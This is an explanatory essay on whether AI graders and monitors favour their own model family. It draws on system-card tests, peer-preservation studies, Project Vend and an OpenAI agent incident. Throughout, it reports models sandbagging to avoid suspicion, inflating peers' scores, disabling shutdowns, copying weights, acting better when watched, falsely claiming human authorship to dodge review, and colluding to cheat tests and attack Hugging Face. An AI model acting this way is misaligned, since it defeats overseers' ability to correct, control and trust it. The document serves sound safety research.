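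Confessions ask a model about an action in its own previous turn, which is the format in which Khullar and colleagues found leniency. Gabriel Wu, who works on confessions, concluded from the results in a comment on the blog post that models do go easier on themselves in this format. But the models that Khullar and colleagues tested had no special training in confessing, so their leniency doesn't show that models trained to confess would be lenient too. Khullar and colleagues also note that the research on confessions does not rely on fixed off-policy examples, the kind of test most likely to hide leniency.

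Training a model to admit factual mistakes may also make it more likely to admit other things. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4.1 to admit such mistakes. The researchers then gave the model a hidden objective to pursue alongside a user's task and questioned it afterwards. It tended to confess the details of the objective, even though it had been instructed to conceal them.

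A self-report can reveal things that an outside monitor would miss. Dietz and colleagues used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit a set of invented flaws in its reward system and to deny doing so. They trained a small set of extra weights, switched on only after the model has answered, to produce an honest review of the answer. In the best version, the review flagged 96.6 percent of the answers that exploited a flaw and passed 95.3 percent of the clean ones. Without the extra weights, the model never admitted to exploiting a flaw. An ordinary copy of Llama 3.3 70B, reading the same answers as an outside monitor, flagged 46.1 percent.

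The outside reviewer was at a disadvantage because the flaws were fictional and it had never learned about them. The reviewer with the extra weights shared the trained model's knowledge of them, and in one review it reported adding a country's population because the reward system favoured such details. A monitor from another developer would also lack that knowledge. Separating the monitor from the model protects against leniency, but it can also leave the monitor without information about what the model has learned to do.

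## What developers find when they test their own models before release

A developer assessing a new model has to choose between a related checker and an outside one. Anthropic relies heavily on related checkers, using Claude models to read and grade much of what a new Claude model does in its safety tests. It publishes the results in a system card, which accompanies the model's release and describes its tests and risks. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, Anthropic warns that a Claude grader could collude with the model it is grading, intentionally or by accident. If the grader recognised that model as itself, or as another Claude with the same quirks, it might grade too favourably.

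### Claude models as graders

In Anthropic's automated audit, an investigator model puts the new model into made-up situations and looks for misbehaviour. The audit of Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic described in September 2026, consisted of about 4,100 investigations, most with many separate conversations. People could hardly read them all closely, so the company depends on Claude models to report accurately what happened.

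A grader can also determine which transcripts researchers read. To look for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities), Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade 1,000 transcripts from tests of Mythos Preview. Researchers then read the 20 transcripts, or parts of transcripts, that scored above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging or above 3 out of 10 for anything concerning. They classed one of the 20 as possible sandbagging. In it, Mythos Preview had found several high-scoring answers by cheating, and it submitted one of the less accurate ones because a perfect score would look suspicious. If the grader had scored this behavior too leniently, no researcher would have read the transcript.

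Claude models also monitor Claude agents in Anthropic's everyday work. When Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could carry out sabotage unnoticed, it used Claude Opus 4.8 as the monitor, with the prompt it uses to monitor its agents internally. At least within Anthropic, this largely supports one premise of the monitoring argument, that agents and their monitors come from the same model family.

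### One transcript with two labels

Anthropic tests for favouritism by changing who the grader thinks wrote a transcript:

1. A small Claude model produces transcripts of an agent at work. In some of them the agent does something unacceptable, such as giving itself extra permissions or misleading the user.
2. The model under test reads a transcript. The prompt tells it that either Claude or another frontier model produced the transcript.
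3. It scores how safe the agent's behaviour was, on a scale from 0 to 10.
4. Anthropic subtracts the average score under the other model's label from the average score under the Claude label.

If a grader scores transcripts 3.4 on average when they are labelled as Claude's and 3.0 when the same transcripts are labelled as another model's, its bias is 0.4 points. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes four versions of this test. The system prompt, which holds the standing instructions for a conversation, either tells the grader that it is Claude or leaves this out, and the grader either reasons in writing before scoring or doesn't.

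The small model that writes the transcripts is not one of the models under test. Anthropic chose it so that the test would not measure whether graders can spot their own work unprompted. Each transcript appears under both labels, so differences in quality can't explain a gap between the scores. The September card calls the result "self-recognition bias", but the prompt names the author, so a grader doesn't have to recognise anything.

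A grader that gives higher scores under the Claude label may be relying on reputation rather than showing favouritism. It may have learned that Claude models tend to behave well, and so give a doubtful action the benefit of the doubt, as it might for any developer with a good reputation. The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 suggest that reputation is not the only cause. Its bias was larger when the system prompt reminded it that it was Claude, though the reminder contained no information about how well Claude models behave. Giving the same labelled transcripts to another company's model would show how much of the effect is due to reputation.

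### Results from Haiku 4.5 to Mythos 5.1

| Grader | Extra points for transcripts labelled as Claude's |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Measurable, especially when reminded that it was Claude |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | Less than 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Noticeable in three of the four versions |
| Claude Mythos Preview (an earlier version) | Less than 0.1, not significant |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Small but significant, up to 0.4 in one version |
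| Claude Opus 4.8 | None measurable in any version |
| Claude Mythos 5 | None significant |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.1, statistically clear |

The result for Mythos 5 comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It should also hold for Fable 5, the version on general release, because the two have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 came out between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, and neither model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) lists a self-preference test in its contents.

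The bias has varied between models rather than steadily fading as they improved. It was low in Opus 4.6, higher in Opus 4.7, absent in Opus 4.8 and present again in Mythos 5.1, so a good result for one model is weak evidence about the next. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Mythos 5.2.

Some of these ups and downs may be noise. The April card calls a bias of just under 0.2 "very marginal", while the September card calls 0.1 "clear". "Clear" describes how confident Anthropic is that the bias exists, which depends partly on how many transcripts the grader scored. Mythos Preview's bias may have been nearly as large as Mythos 5.1's without being statistically significant. Chance can also make an unbiased model look biased. If a company ran four versions of the test on each of five unbiased models, about one of the 20 results would be significant at the usual 95 percent level.

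The averages could also hide more serious leniency. If a grader raised its score by 5 points for one transcript in 50 and treated the rest fairly, its average bias would be 0.1 points. This would be more worrying than slight leniency towards every transcript, because a transcript that moves 5 points may drop out of the set that people read. This is plausible, because Khullar and colleagues found rare but extreme changes of this kind in their computer tasks.

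Harmless transcripts can also lower the average bias. An agent that did nothing wrong may score close to 10 under either label, which leaves a lenient grader little room to add points. If half of the transcripts were like this and the bias on the other half were 0.4 points, the overall figure would be about 0.2. Anthropic's system cards for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 describe grading only transcripts that contain unacceptable behaviour, whereas earlier graders saw a mixture. The later tests may therefore be stricter.

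A model's bias matters most when Anthropic later uses that model to assess others. Opus 4.8 showed no measurable bias before it became the monitor for the sabotage tests on Mythos 5.1. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to look for sandbagging in 780 transcripts from tests of Opus 4.8, and an earlier version of Mythos Preview had also scored close to zero for bias. The sandbagging check on Mythos Preview itself is less reassuring because the grader, Sonnet 4.6, noticeably favoured the Claude label in most versions of the bias test.

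### How a lenient grader could score zero

Anthropic's test uses stated authorship. In the experiments by Khullar and colleagues, stated authorship affected ratings much less than a patch's position in the conversation did. A low score therefore rules out only one way a grader might favour its own model family. A grader could ignore what the prompt says about the author and still be lenient towards text that reads like Claude's.

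Such a grader might look unbiased because it is good at recognising Claude. Suppose it adds 1 point to every transcript it attributes to Claude. If it always follows the label, its measured bias is 1 point. If it instead recognises Claude's style and rejects a label naming another company 80 percent of the time, it adds 1 point under the Claude label and an average of 0.8 points under the other, so its measured bias falls to 0.2. If it always rejected the false label, its measured bias would be zero, although it would still add a full point to every Claude transcript in real assessments.

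The blogger thezvi, who reviews system cards, argues in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that the method no longer works for roughly this reason. Using a different Haiku model as the writer does not stop a current Claude from recognising the text as Claude-like. When Desai and colleagues asked who had written a text, the best models of late 2026 almost always recognised Claude's prose, which supports the objection. But an agent's transcript contains a lot of code, commands and tool output, which may reveal its author less easily, and nobody asks the grader to consider who wrote it. The objection also can't explain the positive results, where the labels must have had some influence on Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5.1.

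thezvi also objects to lying to the models, and proposes giving the grader real transcripts by Claude and by other companies' models, then comparing its scores with those of a different judge. As an illustration, suppose that a Claude grader gives Claude transcripts an average of 7.0 and the others 6.0, while the second judge gives them 6.6 and 6.2. The Claude grader favours Claude by 1.0 point and the second judge by 0.4, so the Claude grader's excess is 0.6 points.

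This test would be closer to a real assessment and would detect leniency from any source, including shared blind spots, but its results would be harder to interpret. To avoid adding a bias of its own, the second judge should come from a developer whose models are not being graded. Even then, a gap between the two judges' scores would not show whether the Claude grader recognised models from its own family or merely shared their idea of acceptable behaviour. The label test isolates one cause better, provided that graders believe the labels. Running both would show whether a grader that ignores labels still favours its own family.

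Authorship labels can also be false outside a test, since a model may supply them itself. Anthropic lists a case among Mythos 5's shortcomings in which the model tried to avoid a second review by claiming that a human had written its code. Such a claim could mislead a monitor that was more lenient with people's work than with an AI's, even if the monitor had no bias towards copies of itself.

### Flawed work in the model's own turns

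Another Anthropic test, designed to measure honesty, is closer to the setup in which Khullar and colleagues found leniency. Anthropic prefilled a model's turns with coding work that had not fully succeeded. For example, some tests failed or a requested feature was missing. The user then asked for a summary of the work, sometimes adding praise for a great job. The user didn't ask whether anything was wrong, so the model had to volunteer the problems.

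Opus 4.8 failed to mention important problems in 3.7 percent of these summaries, and Mythos Preview in 27.6 percent. The work's place in the conversation implies that the model did it, so Mythos Preview may have been hiding what looked like its own mistakes. But there was no comparison in which the same work appeared in a user's message, so the omissions could equally come from a habit of summarizing anyone's work too favorably.

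The low figure for Opus 4.8 also calls for caution. Anthropic acknowledges that the inserted work was off-policy and that the transcripts were shorter than many in which the problem occurs in practice. Off-policy tests can hide leniency, so Opus 4.8 might be less forthcoming about mistakes it actually made than the test suggests.

The UK's AI Security Institute ran a related behavioural test, and Anthropic reproduces the results in the Opus 5 card. The institute gave models a prefilled history in which they were already undermining safety research, then checked whether they continued. Mythos 5 actively continued in 13.6 percent of cases, compared with 1.7 percent for Mythos Preview, 0.8 percent for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and 0.1 percent (2 of 1,482) for Opus 5.

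Continuing sabotage is different from grading it leniently, and a model may continue simply because the task is under way. Still, the models rank very differently here than in the label test. Mythos 5 had no significant bias towards transcripts labelled as Claude's, yet it was by far the most likely to continue bad behaviour that the conversation presented as its own. Opus 4.7 favoured the Claude label but hardly ever continued the behaviour. A developer that ran only the label test would have missed this difference.

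### Telling real users from imitations

In April, Anthropic also tested whether a model can pick out text that it wrote while imitating a person. The researchers took a sample of the company's own sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, and had a model produce a fake version of the user's side:

1. They summarised each user's manner and each of the user's messages.
2. A model expanded every summary into a full message, using the description of the user and the assistant's preceding replies.
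3. The same model, acting as a judge, saw the real and the imitation transcript as a pair and gave a probability for which one contained the human's messages.

Anthropic tested whether Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview could each tell a real user from the model's own imitation of that user. More capable models did better. Mythos Preview wrote more convincing imitations, with long, specific file paths, natural typos, unexplained commands and generally shorter messages. When Haiku 4.5 was the judge, it mistook many of these features for signs of AI writing.

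Each model judged only its own imitations, so its score rises with its skill at detecting imitations and falls with its skill at producing them. Anthropic infers from the rising scores that detection is improving faster than production. Having all four models judge one another's imitations as well as their own, in 16 combinations instead of four, would separate the two skills and show whether a model is especially good or bad at spotting its own imitations.

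The test provides little evidence of self-recognition in the strict sense because the judge only had to identify the human's text, as in earlier tests that paired a model's text with a person's. A stricter version would pair two imitations of the same user by different models and ask the judge which one it had written.

The result matters more for the reliability of safety tests, because Anthropic's audit depends on an investigator model that often plays the user. A model that can tell a simulated user from a real one has a clue that it is being tested. AISI found a similar trend with whole sessions. When it showed models real deployment data alongside a synthetic reproduction, Opus 5 identified the real data 95 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for Opus 4.7. AISI had prompted the models to look for the difference, so they may notice it less often in the middle of a task.

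The same skill could be useful to an agent that takes instructions. If another AI system posed as the user and approved a risky command, an agent that noticed the message didn't sound human would have a reason to check. But AI systems are also getting better at imitating users, and an attacker could copy a real user's typos and file paths.

### Anthropic as its own examiner

Anthropic designs these tests, runs them on its own products and decides which cards include them. It has an interest in low scores, because a biased grader would cast doubt on much of the rest of the card. But the company did publish the unfavourable results for Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5.1, which makes its reporting more credible. The sizes of the measured biases are also plausible, since some outside experiments with labels found similarly small effects. The table covers only one developer's models, so it can't show whether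 GPT or Gemini graders favour models from their own families.

A model could also affect its own assessment in ways other than favourable grading. *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi's review of an earlier system card, relays a concern raised by Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, that Opus 4.6 and other Claude models had done so much of the work of evaluating Opus 4.6. Under time pressure, Anthropic had also used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that ran its evaluations. A mistake left in that software could distort a result even if every grader were fair, and a label test would not detect it.

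Claude models also review the finished assessment. thezvi writes that Mythos Preview, apparently with access to Anthropic's internal discussions, reviewed the company's assessment of Opus 4.7 and found it fair, if a bit mild in places. Anthropic had asked whether the summary matched its internal findings, which is narrower than asking whether those findings were right. Drake Thomas of Anthropic defended the practice by arguing that outsiders can more easily trust a company not to lie about a model's answer than to judge a messy question well when it has a stake in the outcome.

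That defence works only if the reviewer would object to a bad summary. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, suggested testing this by making the summary unreasonable to varying degrees and checking whether the verdict changes. thezvi would also let selected outsiders question the reviewing model at length while it has internal access, with monitoring to prevent leaks. AISI already tests Claude models before release, but its work on Opus 5 covered sabotage of safety research, refusals to help with such research and the ability to tell tests from real use, not favouritism among graders.

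Anthropic has also begun to test how its models reason about decisions that involve copies of themselves. The Opus 4.7 card, which thezvi quotes, explains that a model's preference for evidential or causal decision theory gives some indication of how future models might deal with their copies. The questions require only a basic familiarity with these theories and measure which choice a model endorses in a described dilemma. A model might choose differently when it has a task to finish and the other agent is real.

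## How models treat copies and other models in simulations

In a simulation, a model has to act, not just say which choice it endorses. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had models play a public goods game, a standard economics experiment on whether people will contribute to something that benefits a whole group.

### Playing against one's own name

Two players each receive 10 points a round and decide, without seeing the other's choice, how many to put into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.6 and splits it equally. A player who contributes *C* points, when the two together contribute *T*, earns

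(10 − *C*) + 1.6*T*/2

Suppose A contributes 8 points and B contributes 2. The pot of 10 grows to 16, so each player gets 8 back. A kept 2 points and ends with 10, while B kept 8 and ends with 16. Each point a player contributes returns only 0.8 to that player, so a player that cares only about its own score should contribute nothing. But the other player also gets 0.8, so the pair gains 0.6 on every point. Two players who contribute everything earn 16 each, compared with 10 each if they contribute nothing.

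Long and Teplica paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3 235B, in games of 20 rounds. The players learned the total contribution after every round. The researchers told a model to put collective welfare first, told it to maximise its own payoff, or gave it only the rules. They also described the opponent either as another AI agent or by the model's own name, so GPT-4o might be told that it would play against GPT-4o. In the first two of the three studies, the opponent described by the model's own name was actually a different model.

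In these games, a model could tell who its opponent was only from the prompt. All it saw of the opponent's play was numbers, which have practically no style, so no recognition was involved. The table shows how many more points (out of 10) a model contributed when the prompt gave the model's own name as the opponent's, in games where both players had the same goal.

| Model | First study, collective goal | First study, selfish goal | Second study, collective goal | Second study, selfish goal |
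|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +3.3 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.8 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

In the first study, selfish models gave more to a supposed copy, as superrational players would. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4 together contributed 6.2 points more per round, which raised their joint earnings by 3.7 points. Models with a collective goal gave less, which superrationality doesn't explain. Long and Teplica suggest that these models may have been wary of an opponent as capable as themselves.

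The first study also reminded the models of the rules and the opponent's name in every round. Sonnet 4 occasionally called this odd, and in one game it remarked on the seventh reminder. For the second study, Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, dropped the reminders and stopped asking for reasoning before each contribution. They describe the resulting effect as slightly less pronounced, but it seems to have shrunk by more than that. Across all combinations of goals, 26 of the 36 average changes in the first study were larger than one point, compared with 2 of 36 in the second. Some changes also reversed direction. When the prompt gave Sonnet 4's own name as the opponent's, a selfish Sonnet 4 facing a GPT-4o with a collective goal contributed 3.9 points more in the first study but 0.3 points less in the second.

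In the third study, four copies of one model played together, so any prompt that named the opponents named them correctly. With a collective goal, copies of Sonnet 4 now contributed up to 2.5 points more when the prompt named their opponents, and copies of Llama 4 up to 1.5 points more. With a selfish goal, copies of Qwen3 also contributed more, while copies of Llama 4 contributed less. GPT-4o showed no significant change. The models couldn't check the name, so its accuracy alone can't explain why Sonnet 4 contributed more. The larger group might explain it, or all the players now reacting in the same way.

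It is also unclear whether the models understood that they were supposedly playing themselves. The prompt named the opponent but did not use the word "yourself". In one game, Sonnet 4 reasoned that the name "Claude Sonnet 4" suggested "I'm playing against another AI". Long and Teplica also did not test a prompt that named a different model, such as telling GPT-4o that it would face Gemini, so some of the effect may come from giving the opponent any name at all.

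Copies of a model can also make the same choice when doing so hurts them. In the minority game, an odd number of players each choose one of two options, and those who chose the less popular one win. *Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) describes a pilot with 11 agents, some running on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A single Pro agent had a small, uncertain advantage, which disappeared when there were two or three. Six Pro agents did worse than the five weaker ones. If all six pick the same option, they are the majority and lose whatever the others do. This can happen without the agents recognising one another, as long as they follow the same rule. The pilot covered one pair of models and one prompt, with at most three runs per setting.

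### Protecting another model from shutdown

Only points were at stake in those games. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) put models in situations where doing their job honestly would lead to another model's shutdown. The setting is a fictional company called OpenBrain, according to Kahn (2026) in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*. One model, the critic, either assesses the work of another model, its peer, or manages files that include the peer's weights. Nobody asks the critic to protect the peer. In one scenario, the company retires any model that scores below a threshold, and the peer's answers are bad enough to fail.

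All eight models that Potter and colleagues tested sometimes acted to protect a peer model from being shut down. They were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and three open-weight models from Chinese companies (GLM 4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1). Some gave the peer higher marks than it deserved. Others interfered with the shutdown, copied the peer's weights to another machine, or followed the rules only when they thought people were watching.

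The rates depended heavily on the model and the scenario. Kahn reports that in 99.7 percent of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a peer it had worked well with, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse the task openly, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that its peer deserved an appeal. An open refusal obstructs the people in charge, but it is less of a problem for monitoring than an inflated score because they can see it and reassign the task.

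The critic learned about its past relationship with the peer from company records or a summary of its own memory. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication by other researchers, lists the trust scores in those records as 9.5 out of 10 for a good relationship, 5.2 for a mixed one and 2.1 for a bad one. Critics most strongly protected peers with whom they had a good relationship, but they also protected some they recognised as uncooperative.

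The replication covered five of the eight models and focused on the kinds of misconduct for which Potter and colleagues had found significant effects. In most scenarios, protection again increased with the quality of the relationship. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones, but the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. Potter and colleagues also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with their own unchanged set-up, possibly because Google had changed the model without changing its name. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than specific figures such as 99.7 percent.

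A peer's existence also made models more protective of themselves. According to Kahn, Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31 percent of trials on average when it had a peer, and in 1 percent when it did not. Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that its peer would "lose its partner". Rundong Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, found the same pattern in a separate experiment with four models. When the situation included a peer, self-preservation rose from 1 to 43 percent in GPT-4o and from 2 to 83 percent in Gemini 3 Flash. But some of the four models worked around the shutdown, some refused on principle and some complied fully, so not every model protects a peer in every set-up.

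### Copies, relatives or strangers

These results could be an extreme form of self-preference if the critics identified their peers as copies of themselves. If they identified the peers as different models, this kind of leniency would not require self-recognition. Potter and colleagues describe the behaviour as protecting "another model", which doesn't establish how the critics identified their peers. Cierra's *When AI Models Form Alliances*, a company blog post, quotes a refusal in which a Gemini model calls its peer "Gemini Agent 2", so at least that critic had reason to identify its peer as a related model.

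A better test replaces the peer with something the critic cannot mistake for itself. The replication did this with four models, keeping the history of the relationship the same but making the peer a human employee who would lose their job if the critic gave a low score. The models protected people and AI systems to a similar extent, with no significant difference. A separate check found that the critics' reports treated the employee as a person in at least 99.8 percent of runs.

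A smaller preference for AI peers could still exist. The replication used 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and relationship, so a difference between two rates near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 20 points. A direct comparison between a copy and an unrelated model would also be useful, since a critic could protect everybody and still protect its copies a little more. But self-recognition isn't needed to explain the main effect, because models also bend their assessments to save a human colleague's job.

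This makes some safeguards against self-preference less useful. Hiding who wrote a piece of work would not help if the grader protects any model that stands to lose. Buying the monitor from another developer might not help either. Anthropic's label test would find no bias in a grader that protected Claude and other models equally. A company could instead avoid telling the grader what will happen to a model that fails, and leave the shutdown decision to someone else.

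### Artificial scenarios, role-play and aversion to harm

Potter and colleagues' scenarios combine a fictional company, a record of past cooperation and a shutdown that depends on one model's verdict. A critic model might treat such a scenario as fiction and play the role of a loyal colleague. Most monitors face less dramatic choices, such as whether to reject a faulty patch, which doesn't lead to the shutdown of the agent that wrote it.

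Kahn relates a similar criticism of earlier experiments, in which models used blackmail to avoid being shut down. Google DeepMind researchers found in March 2026 that this behaviour came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the goal. Without such language, which companies hardly ever use, the risk fell almost to zero. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the work on peer-preservation, replied that her team's prompts did not contain such language. That answers the specific criticism, but a document that rates the critic model's trust in its peer at 9.5 out of 10 may be another kind of hint.

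The team also ran the weight-copying scenarios in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, software that companies use to run real agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro still copied the weights frequently, so the result is less likely to depend on unusual research software, although the situation was invented.

Potter and colleagues list several possible explanations, including role-play, imitation of patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training, and a real motive to preserve other models. Dawn Song says they don't know which is right. The similar results for human employees and Claude Haiku 4.5's ethical objections fit an aversion to harm better than loyalty among AI systems. Kahn adds that Anthropic promises in Claude's constitution to try to preserve the weights of retired models, which might suggest to Claude that deleting a model is serious.

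The models' written reasoning is only limited evidence of whether they were playing a part. In the replication, Kimi K2.5 noted the conflict with its instructions and gave a reason for going ahead in 99 percent of the transcripts with misconduct, so it had not simply misunderstood its task. But a model playing a part would also write down its character's reasons, and the 99 percent figure relies on classification by another model, GPT-4.1-mini.

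More reasoning increased peer protection in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2. Within the Qwen3.5 family, larger models generally protected their peers less. The replication suggests that smaller models may apply their safety training less well or be worse at noticing that they are being tested. If the second explanation is right, the larger models' better behaviour might not carry over to ordinary use.

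Post-training changed the form of the misconduct more than its amount. In three successive versions of the small model OLMo-3-7B, the combined rate for the four kinds of misconduct was 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1 percent. The rate of copying weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8 percent, while the rate of behaving better when observed rose from 0.7 to 5.0 percent. A developer that tested only for copied weights would have thought training had solved most of the problem.

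Dawn Song argues that the practical implications are the same whatever the mechanism, and that people need to monitor models' reasoning and behaviour fully. That is right for a company that already relies on a critic of this kind, but the mechanism matters more when the company tries to fix the problem. If the critic is averse to harm, hiding the consequences of its judgments from it should help. If it is merely playing along with a dramatic story, it may already be reliable in routine work.

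### A shop manager that approved too much

There is less evidence from real operations, but two cases resemble the situations that raise concerns about copies. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude model called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's offices, with real goods and real money. Claudius gave away too much, so Anthropic added a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash that ran on the same model.

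Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80 percent after Cash arrived, but Cash tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop the full price. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price, neither agent objected. Another employee had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

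Anthropic says Cash had many of the same blind spots as Claudius because they were the same model. It also suspects that many of the agents' problems came from their training to be helpful. It doesn't mention self-recognition, and the case gives little reason to suspect it. The leniency benefited customers rather than Claudius, and a manager running on another developer's model might have been just as eager to please. The case is still a practical example of a model supervising a copy of itself poorly.

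### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

A much larger case of cooperation between copies occurred during internal tests at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents working separately on a test of hacking skills. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they worked together on ways to cheat the test. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

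Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on one unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, so most of the cooperation was between copies. They seem to have cooperated more because of their tasks than because of their shared identity. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in learning how the test scored them, while 21 mentioned helping peers, strengthening the group or returning favours. Still, some ran experiments that could ruin their own chances but might help the others. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the agents' training had included collaboration with other agents in certain cases, which might explain much of this behaviour.

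The agents also did not rely on style to identify one another. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) recounts that the agent that created the main message board handed its work to a successor with a larger computing budget. The two called each other exact duplicates, meaning that they had the same task, not the same weights. Agents used names that anyone could copy, and one accidentally posted under another's name. In response, some began to sign messages cryptographically, and 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages by 13 July. This suggests that they could not reliably recognise an author from the text.

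Agents often understood messages that seemed too brief for an outsider to follow. Wijk and colleagues think this may be because the agents were instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

The agents were also poor checks on one another. A search of the transcripts found only three to six in which an agent considered alerting people to what was going on, and none of those agents did. Some thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. The agents did occasionally restrain each other. One agent vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to private data because it considered this social engineering, and the agent that proposed the plan dropped it.

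The investigation produced something close to a monitor excusing its own model. Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse around 1,300 transcripts. Its analyses often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they described. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under a harmless description, but Sol's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent suggested that the first might even have overstated the concern, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the action.

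Wijk and colleagues did not notice Sol lying, but could not rule it out. Sol may have been charitable towards the agents because it recognised a related model, or because it picked up their viewpoint while summarising their long transcripts. One set of 1,196 transcripts could be used to test whether Sol favours its own copies, since copies of Sol wrote 122 of them and the research model wrote the other 1,074. If it does, Sol should be more charitable than a reader from another developer, and the difference should be larger for the 122 transcripts than for the rest.
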